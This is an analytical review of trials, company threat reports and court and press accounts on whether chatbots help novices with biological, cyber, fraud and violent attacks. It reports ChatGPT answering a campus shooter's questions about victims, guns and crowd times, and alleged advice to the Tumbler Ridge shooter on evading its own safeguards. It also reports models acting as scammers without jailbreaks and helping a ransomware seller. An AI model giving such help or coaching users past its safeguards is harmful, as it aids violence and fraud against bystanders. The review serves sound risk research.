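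If AISI marked the novices' protocols in the same way, a lenient grader might not distort the comparison, because it might be equally lenient to both groups. It would exaggerate the uplift if it overrated long, fluent text, which people with chatbots produce more of. In Zhang and colleagues' study, chatbot users' notes were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear.

### Trials for hacking, fraud and violence

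Hacking has trials comparable to those in biology. An early one, in Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), found that novices completed 22% more phases of simulated attacks with a language model than without one (39 versus 32). The difference was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice because everyone worked without the model first.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 157 people to work with or without AI. RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three complete attack exercises, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for more technical participants. Hardly anyone in either group finished the harder exercises.

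Most of the trial's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, but there may still have been uplift. With 40 novices in each group, for instance, a difference of 18 points would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect that would matter a great deal in practice.

The trial also provides better evidence than the 89.6% figure on how people deal with refusals. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. So about a fifth of the AI users had to keep trying and were willing to, though they were volunteers in an authorised exercise and had no reason to fear a ban or police attention.

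*Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a smaller trial in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking scenarios. Those with code from a model got nearly one step further on average. The models rarely refused to help with such tasks, even when they recognised the safety concern in a separate test. Experiments on models' internal activity found the same gap between recognising harm and refusing.

RAND's result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, in April 2026, using prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Participants in RAND's trial had spent up to eight hours on the challenges using chatbots from August 2025, and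 almost none had solved the harder ones. But nobody was defending the targets, so the agent's success does not show that a novice could now break into a well-run company.

Research on fraud has mostly tested instead whether a model can do the swindler's work. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models by asking them, without any jailbreak, to play the seller in a marketplace scam. Eight complied in almost every conversation, and 61% of the 1,200 conversations ended with the buyer paying in advance. The same model also played the buyer, so that percentage is weak evidence of how real customers would respond. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) used real people. The 22 participants who completed its main experiment each chatted with a trained human partner and a language model, without knowing that one of them was a machine.

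Neither study compared novice fraudsters with and without a chatbot. Their designs still suit small scams, which take little knowledge and a lot of talking. The 1,200 marketplace conversations cost at most $18 to run. A person who learns nothing from a chatbot could still commit far more fraud with one, and a test of knowledge would not measure that increase.

For explosives and shootings, no published trial appears to have compared novices with and without a chatbot. Claims about how much chatbots help with such attacks are therefore based on analogies with biology and hacking. The analogy is poor for shootings, which require much less technical knowledge.

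### From a good answer to a completed act

Even in biology, a higher score on a written test is only indirect evidence of greater danger. Experts write test questions to probe a particular piece of knowledge. Pencharz and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a real user would need that knowledge, or whether having it would remove the obstacle that was stopping them. A novice's score on such questions could rise from 5% to 17% while the novice remained stuck at the same point in a real project.

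The time limits cause a different problem. If a task takes one hour with a chatbot and three hours without, a trial with a 90-minute limit will show everyone succeeding with the chatbot and nobody without it, while a trial with a four-hour limit will show no difference. An attacker who has months to prepare is closer to the four-hour case. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the control group's scores stayed almost flat over time, so a slightly longer limit would probably not have closed the gap, but six hours is still a short time to learn a subject.

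Differences in motivation could make the measured uplift too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues paid participants by the hour, reported no bonus for correct answers to the written questions, and let participants stop when they felt they were making no progress. Someone planning an attack might work much harder with only a search engine, which would shrink the uplift. They might also work harder with the chatbot and learn to use it better, which would increase it. Most people who could pass such a test have no wish to hurt anyone, so the number of capable novices is not an estimate of the number of attackers.

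Harmless stand-in tasks make these trials possible, but they remove some of the obstacles an attacker would face. A participant planning a modified petunia doesn't have to buy anything suspicious or hide the work, and a chatbot has no reason to refuse. Researchers can use a stand-in to test how well a model explains a procedure, but not how often a refusal would have prevented the explanation.

Novices are also bad at knowing when they are wrong. When participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they were 100% confident, chatbot users were right about 45% of the time and the control group about 35%. If a project needed five such answers to be right, and each had an independent 45% chance, all five would be right less than 2% of the time. The odds are better in a real project, because a failed step can reveal a mistake and the person can ask again. Written tests leave out this trial and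 error, during which a chatbot may help most or a novice may get hopelessly stuck.

Computer-based tests come fairly close to real hacking and fraud, except that they lack real defenders and victims. An agent that writes working attack code can also run it, as Claude Code did in RAND's follow-up, and a convincing message to a fraud victim is already much of the crime. The tests are less realistic for biology, where someone still has to do the procedure by hand.

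## Trials in which novices work in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of novices doing laboratory biology, an eight-week study of 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the chatbot group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet. The chatbot group was no more likely to finish, although novices with chatbots had done much better on written biology tasks.

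### Thirty-nine sessions without instructions

The tasks used low-risk materials to model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants first practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The final task was measuring genetic material.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a short statement of what each task had to produce, but no instructions, so they had to work out the procedure and choose materials from a list that included things they didn't need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

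No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. But half came from the biological sciences, so many of them knew some biology even though they were new to laboratory work.

The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using chatbots before assigning the groups. The 77 people in the chatbot group could switch between the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For the internet group, the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the group's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in that group said they had occasionally used AI to study anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

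The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. Without such precautions, researchers with dozens of possible measures can choose whichever one happens to look striking. The staff who checked the samples also didn't know which group each sample came from.

### Nine finishers

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with chatbots and five without them did so. If chatbots made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of those nine people in the chatbot group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

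| Task | Chatbot group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Active Site points out that so few participants finished that one or two lucky ones could have changed the result. Two more finishers in the chatbot group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the internet-only group's 6.6%. The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet-only group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the true rate with a chatbot could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

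The researchers had expected far more people to finish, at rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. They chose a sample large enough to have about a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but a chatbot that nearly doubled a novice's chance of finishing could easily have produced the same result.

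### Further along, but not finished

A chatbot can help participants get further in a task even if they don't finish it. When the researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounted for this, the probability that chatbots helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

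The clearest gain was in growing cells, which the chatbot group managed about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of chatbot users succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of the others (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks this way, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one P value that low about 10% of the time.

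After the trial, the researchers also pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. The pooled estimate suggests that a chatbot makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but a modest benefit is still the best interpretation because nearly all the measures lean in that direction.

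People in the chatbot group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them find out why an experiment was failing. The chatbot group's belief that the chatbots were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

The researchers offer two kinds of explanation for the small effect. Participants may have been poor at getting useful answers from the models or unable to recognise wrong ones, or the work may have depended on skills that are hard to learn from text. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know what the chatbots advised and what participants then did in the laboratory.

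### Bad advice on the DNA task

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the DNA task, on which the chatbot group had done slightly worse. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method. Both choices required only a computer, so a chatbot should have been especially useful for them.

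In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several options at once, and according to their notebooks, a good number then used the wrong ones. These counts therefore don't establish that most of the failures happened during the lab work.

| Stage reached in the chatbot group | People |
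|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 31 had made a wrong choice before the hands-on work began. The other 17 failed with an approach that could have worked. At the bench, 21% of the original 56 succeeded, compared with 41% of the 29 who had a workable approach.

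Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate could be "as high as" 41%, because it is unknown whether the other 31 would also have made mistakes at the bench. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work, in which case the rate for the rest would have been below 41% even with perfect advice.

A wrong choice doesn't necessarily come from the chatbot's advice either, since a participant can ask a bad question or ignore a good answer. But the transcripts contained frequent incorrect advice, and the trial's researchers had already reported that the models often recommended the wrong materials for this task. AISI found a similar weakness when it tested models without human users. The models could retrieve the data for a design of this general kind but had difficulty completing the design.

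The chatbots' advice was apparently no worse than what people found for themselves, since participants in the internet group requested correct materials at a similar rate. In that group, 18% completed the task, which left room for a better chatbot to help, but the models of mid-2025 did not.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. They also cope much better with poorly written questions, which may be just as important for novices, who often don't know what information to include. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. But their evidence is about the quality of the models' answers, and at least 17 people in 2025 had a workable approach and still failed.

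### Whether practical skill is a lasting barrier

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach. In a laboratory, it includes a feel for delicate techniques and the judgement to notice when something has gone wrong. If dangerous work depends on tacit knowledge, a chatbot could explain everything correctly and the novice still couldn't do the work, so refusing to explain would prevent little harm.

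*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The trial was based on the premise that the main barrier in many cases is a lack of skill rather than knowledge. Its ten participants, all employees without laboratory experience, were too few to test that premise.

Some of Active Site's results support it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved. The work was also harder for beginners than specialists expected. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virology experts what share of the internet group would finish (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 30%, more than four times the actual rate.

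Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, take the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

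Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can acquire those skills, citing the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international bioengineering competition each year. But most of these people had teachers, and none had to hide their work. The Active Site trial is better evidence for their case because its participants taught themselves. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells growing, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

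But most people can still fail at a project that requires several skills, even if each one is learnable. If a beginner has a 55% chance of mastering each of three independent tasks, the chance of mastering all three is about 17%. More time would raise that figure, and an attacker might have much longer than eight weeks. However, Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

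The disagreement is therefore largely about which skills a dangerous project would require. If Jia and colleagues are right about the simplest routes, lack of experience delays a determined novice by weeks or months. If the project also involves failures that no manual describes, the barrier could last for years, unless chatbots become able to diagnose those failures too.

### Novices and experts

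Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they will benefit from a more capable model before novices do. By the time novices succeed in a trial, people with some training may have had useful help for a long time. Past attackers were often trained, too. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, included science graduates, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at an army laboratory.

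The argument for studying novices is mostly that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. A novice's chance of success would have to be 1,500 times lower than an expert's for the two groups to be equally dangerous. This assumes that murderous intent is as rare among biologists as among everyone else. It also leaves out the people in between, such as a biology graduate stuck on one problem, whom a chatbot could plausibly help more than it helps a beginner or a professor.

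The choice of group also affects how much refusals hinder legitimate research. People with some training ask questions much like those of honest scientists, so a model that refused to answer them would often refuse the scientists too.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published reflections by a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial. The researcher wants studies of expert teams to begin now, but expects them to be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much chatbots help experts.

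### Evidence on newer models

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published either. The most relevant statement comes from AISI, which reported in December 2025 that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a chatbot. Those who used the chatbot more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

AISI reports no success rates or control group for these studies. Its statement shows that novices with chatbots sometimes succeed, but some might have succeeded without them. Heavier users may also have been more determined or spent longer in the laboratory. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not significantly predict success at growing cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to contradict AISI's finding.

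Tests of the models themselves show clear progress. AISI's best-performing models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on written questions about experiments that had gone wrong. In mid-2025, models also outscored experts for the first time on questions with photographs of laboratory work. That ability could help novices with problems they can see but can't describe. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

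However, models with high scores don't always give good guidance. AISI says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the support that a researcher with a doctorate can give. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Active Site's trial, which used models from the same year, provides little evidence that this is true for novices.

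Current models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a research project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 points in real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. They compared each answer with what the laboratory had decided, using 20 to 22 criteria per task. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

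The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it unprompted. A novice could rarely supply such a hint. Choosing the next step in original research is harder than following an established procedure, however, and an agent could lose marks for a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's. The low scores are a reason to doubt that chatbots can replace an experienced supervisor, but they are weaker evidence about help with routine work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test closer to routine work, with 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. Neither this test nor LabBench involves novices.

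### What a null result from 2025 means for refusals

The Active Site trial ran its models without safety classifiers, so it measured roughly what a novice would gain if deployed safeguards failed. In mid-2025, that gain was too small to detect in the number of people who finished, so refusing to help them would probably have stopped few from finishing.

Whether that is still true depends on what held people back. On the DNA task, the success rate among people who requested materials can be written as

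$$\text{success} = a \cdot h$$

Here *a* is the share who had a workable approach and *h* is the share of those who then carried it out. In the chatbot group, *a* was 29 out of 60, or 48%, and *h* was 41%, which gives a success rate of 20%. If a 2026 chatbot raised *a* to 90% and left people's manual skill unchanged, the success rate would rise to about 37%. If the rate for people with only a search engine stayed near 20%, a refusal that sent a novice back to the search engine would then lower the chance of success by about 17 percentage points, whereas in 2025 it would have made almost no difference.

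Better advice on the DNA task would have a smaller effect on how many people completed the whole sequence. Of the 12 people in the chatbot group who completed the DNA task, four also completed the other two core tasks. If the same proportion held, better advice would raise the number who completed all three from four to about seven, or 9% of the group. A repeat of the trial with the same number of people would probably fail to detect this difference. It would need more participants, or a main measure based on progress through the steps.

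Parry and colleagues also asked 77 forecasters, including the virologists, to predict the results. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would finish. After learning the real figures, the forecasters predicted that 7% of a chatbot group would finish in a 2026 repeat of the trial. That prediction, made before the reanalysis appeared, now looks a little low.

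The forecasters treated the trial as relevant to the danger but not decisive. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a catastrophic disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the chatbot group and 5% of the internet group finished, their estimate rose to 0.7%.

If manual skill was the main obstacle instead, improving the written advice or refusing to give it would make less difference. The reanalysis makes this less likely for the DNA task, but it didn't cover the other core tasks in the same way. Even with a chatbot, the success rate for producing the virus was 18%, and the failures there could have quite different causes.

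Waiting for trial results before building safeguards is risky. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and that companies released four new leading models during it. Safeguards also take months to build, so the researcher argues that companies should have them ready before a trial finds large uplift. A company that waits can still tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on an open-weight model once it has been released.

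## Police files, lawsuits and company reports on real misuse

Unlike trials with volunteers, real cases can show whether violent people ask chatbots for help and what they get. Four violent cases involving ChatGPT are relevant: an explosion in Las Vegas, shootings in Florida and British Columbia, and an alleged poisoning in North Carolina. The important details in each are what the person asked, whether the chatbot refused, whether the person then reworded the request, and whether the answer added anything to what was already easy to find.

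These accounts come from people with different interests. Police describe what they found on a device, plaintiffs describe what they hope to prove, and OpenAI describes its own product.

### A soldier in Las Vegas

On New Year's Day 2025, a US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the fireworks and fuel he had loaded into it exploded. The sheriff called the soldier's use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device, according to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025).

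Police said that the soldier had asked about explosives and where to buy fireworks. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) reports that OpenAI told reporters ChatGPT had responded with information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. By OpenAI's account, then, the model answered at least some of the questions despite giving warnings. Neither the police nor the company mentioned any rewording.

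The explosion left seven people with minor injuries and did almost no damage to the hotel, which is hard to reconcile with the term "game-changer." Investigators weren't certain what had set it off, and the cause they thought plausible differed from the one the soldier had asked ChatGPT about. He had written that he did not intend to kill anyone but himself, so the low toll may reflect his intent rather than poor advice. He was also decorated and had twice deployed to Afghanistan, so he is a poor example of a novice.

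### Thirteen thousand messages in Florida

The Florida case has the fullest public record. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded five or six others, depending on the account. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old student, who has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. They gave the Florida Phoenix, a news site, more than 13,000 messages between the student and ChatGPT, going back to March 2024.

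The Phoenix's article, which Orlando Weekly republished, describes the last few hours before the shooting. The student asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and how many victims it usually takes to attract media coverage. ChatGPT answered both questions. Within about two hours, and without asking about the context, it also told him how to fire two kinds of gun and when the student union was busiest. He asked his last question, about operating a shotgun, three minutes before the shooting began.

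The Phoenix describes no refusal of these questions, so the student had no need to reword them. ChatGPT did refuse to continue a sexual role-play on another occasion. It also lost track of context after the student said he was talking to a 15-year-old girl online. It told him this was illegal, but later helped him write messages asking an online girlfriend for nude pictures, apparently without connecting her with the girl.

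The answers about guns and the campus probably added little to what the student could easily learn elsewhere. A manufacturer's manual explains how to operate a gun, and a student can see for himself when a building is crowded. The last answer may have contributed nothing, because it concerned a shotgun and the Associated Press report on PBS describes the gunman firing a handgun. But the student had also asked about a handgun, and his questions suggest that he didn't fully understand the weapons he had, even though the information he lacked was very easy to find.

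An OpenAI spokesperson likewise said that ChatGPT had given factual responses available from many public sources and had not encouraged harm, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). In September 2026, the company asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, it sought to dismiss three suits. It argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. One victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not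 shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

If the information was public, as OpenAI argues, the uplift was probably small, but the company might still have been able to recognise the danger. Its claim that it could not have known is harder to accept, since the student had asked that morning about a shooting at his own university. In the company's favour, the log averages roughly 30 messages a day, many of them about homework, clothes and weight loss. The alarming messages are much easier to pick out afterwards.

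According to FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*, it is still unknown how much the answers affected what the gunman did and whether any response broke OpenAI's policies at the time.

### A banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

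OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that its automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The company closed the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning". Mother Jones (2026) reports that some employees had debated whether to notify the police before the company's leaders decided against it. Plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in April 2026 allege that the safety team urged managers to alert the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026).

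After OpenAI banned her, the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the police had released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, as Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting them beforehand, according to DW.

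OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the ban and the second account. What ChatGPT told her is much less certain and rests on press allegations, not police findings. In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it presented as an account of her conversations. Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relates the account's most important claim for judging refusals, that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its own safeguards. paNOW's *‘Horrifying’* (2026) points out that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT also gave her advice on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies for months.

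If the claim about safeguards is true, this case is the clearest real example of a violent person rewording a request to get past a refusal. It would also make novices' lack of a red-teamer's skill less reassuring, because the chatbot would have supplied some of it. Even then, it would still be unclear whether the answers she got changed the attack.

### A marriage in North Carolina

James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2026 on nine legal grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to kill him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his claim that the chatbot first fuelled her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment.

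Gates calls the chatbot an "echo chamber". According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police. The ban suggests that the company found something it objected to, but it doesn't confirm that ChatGPT wrote a plan or that anyone followed one. The complaint presents one side of the case, and no court has tested it.

| Case | Did the chatbot refuse? | Did the person reword? | Did the answers add anything? |
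|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | It gave warnings, according to OpenAI | Not established | Police say it helped his planning; OpenAI says the information was public |
| Florida | Not the questions about guns and the campus | No need | Probably little knowledge |
| Tumbler Ridge | Suggested by one press account | Alleged in the same account | Not established |
| North Carolina | Not established | Not established | Alleged: a plan and encouragement |

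The only evidence of rewording in these cases is therefore one article with undisclosed sources. The Florida log is consistent with CCDH's test, in which researchers posed as violent teenagers and the chatbot answered without first refusing. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often rewording matters, but they are a reason to worry about chatbots answering the first request at least as much as about jailbreaks.

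### Fraud and hacking

The companies' threat reports are better evidence of uplift than the violent cases, because a user's lack of skill often shows in the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a program, can't explain the errors and asks it to fix them probably couldn't have written the program alone.

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described such a person, who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller charged between $400 and $1,200, and Anthropic judged that they could not have built the software's core parts without Claude. The same report described North Korean workers who held technical jobs at American companies although they apparently could not write basic code or professional English without help. In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that an attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services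 to break into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker tended to move on from well-defended targets, which fits the RAND trial, where AI helped novices mainly with the easiest exercise.

OpenAI drew a more modest conclusion in October 2025, saying that the offenders it had caught were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new abilities from its models. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. The companies' conclusions are compatible, since a tool that only saves a skilled hacker time can give a beginner something they couldn't have made without it.

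Company reports cover only the offenders the company catches, and the company has an interest in presenting them as proof that its monitoring works. It also can't observe what an offender would have done without the model. A would-be ransomware seller could have turned to criminal marketplaces, where finished ransomware has been on sale for years. Compared with buying it there, using Claude may have been cheaper or made the seller less dependent on other criminals.

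Researchers can measure the last step of fraud by testing how people respond. In a 2024 experiment, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent harmless imitation scam emails to 101 people in four groups. In one group, 54% clicked on emails written by language models that had researched the recipients. The share was the same in the group that received emails by human experts, and 12% in the group that received a generic email. Each group had about 25 people, so the margin of error on 54% is about 20 percentage points either way. The models may have been somewhat better or worse than the experts, but they clearly beat the generic message.

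In 2025, Heiding also worked with the news agency Reuters on a test in which 108 older volunteers received scam emails that chatbots had written. About 11% clicked. This shows that such emails can work, but the test included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show that they work better than a swindler's own. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* compared a model with a human partner over a week of chatting. Of the 22 participants, 10 (46%) complied with the model's request and 4 (18%) with the person's.

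A scammer who uses a model to write messages can reach many more victims even if the response rate stays the same, because the model can write far more messages than a person can. Suppose one person can write 20 tailored emails a day and a model can write 2,000. If 1% of recipients lose money in both cases, the average number of victims rises from 0.2 to 20 a day.

Most of these offenders were beginners in some respect, but in September 2026 Anthropic described scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons, according to CBS News. That falls short of evidence that anyone was building a weapon, since much of the same biology is used in medicine. Still, the account is a real example supporting the argument that safeguards should not be designed only around novices.

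### The cases nobody hears about

Police files and lawsuits can show that a person used a chatbot, what they said about their intentions, and which warning signs the company missed, but not how often refusals work, because a successful refusal usually leaves nothing to investigate.

Suppose that 100 attackers consult a chatbot, which refuses 60 of them and answers 40. Lawyers and reporters will be most interested in the 40, so nearly every well-known case will involve an answer, even though the chatbot usually refused. Suppose that another 500 people ask, are refused and drop the idea. No police file will mention them, so a collection of known cases would look the same whether or not they existed.

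Some failures are also missing from these sources, because an attacker may have deleted the conversation, used a chatbot that keeps no records or run an open-weight model at home. All four violent cases involve ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that it's the most dangerous chatbot, because it has an enormous number of users and its developer keeps records that police and courts can request.

Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts the Gates case as the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years. Gates survived, so the count includes at least one attempt, and it covers accusations whether or not they have been proven. Ten is also very few compared with the more than 10,000 homicides in the United States each year. Chatbots may rarely play a part, or investigators may rarely check whether they did.

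Chatbot use alone is weak evidence that a chatbot contributed to an attack. If half of all young adults use a chatbot, about half of young attackers will have a chat history even if chatbots have no effect on violence. The Florida student asked ChatGPT about his homework and his haircuts, so it is not surprising that he also asked it about what was on his mind that morning.

Investigators could better judge how much a chatbot helped someone by comparing the person's chat log with their search history. The chatbot added little if the person had already found the same fact with a search engine, but it probably mattered if they had searched without success, asked the chatbot and acted on its answer within the hour. The comparison would also show whether a user who was refused found the answer elsewhere minutes later. Police have said they are reviewing the Tumbler Ridge shooter's devices and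 online activity, which may allow such a comparison.

### What limits ordinary violence

The four cases suggest that ordinary violence usually depends less on knowledge than on motive, access to a weapon, opportunity and the willingness to go through with it. The Florida gunman had guns and was on a campus full of people. The Tumbler Ridge shooter began by killing her own family at home. People committed such attacks long before chatbots existed, most of them without special training.

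A simple model shows why this limits how much a chatbot's information can add. Let *n* be the number of people seriously considering an attack, *a* the share who attempt one, and *s* the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\text{attacks} = n \cdot a \cdot s$$

Better information mainly raises *s*. The numbers below are invented.

| | *n* | *a* | *s* | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attack | 10,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 8 |
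| Same, with perfect information | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 10 |
| Same, but twice as many people try | 10,000 | 0.2% | 80% | 16 |
| Difficult attack | 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Same, with better information | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1 |

Better information can multiply the number of successful attacks several times over when nearly all attempts fail, but even perfect information can add only a quarter more when most attempts already succeed. So refusing to explain a difficult biological procedure could prevent much more harm than refusing to explain how to use a kitchen knife. Explosives and poisons probably lie in between, since the materials may be ordinary but mistakes are common.

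The model leaves out how many people each attack harms. Someone who learns when a building is busiest may hurt more people without being any more likely to succeed, so knowledge of the place may matter more in a shooting than knowledge of the weapon. Information might also raise *a*, because some people may hold back only until they believe they know how to carry out an attack.

### Planning, speed and encouragement

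The argument that chatbots give real help to people committing ordinary violence rests largely on kinds of help other than supplying facts.

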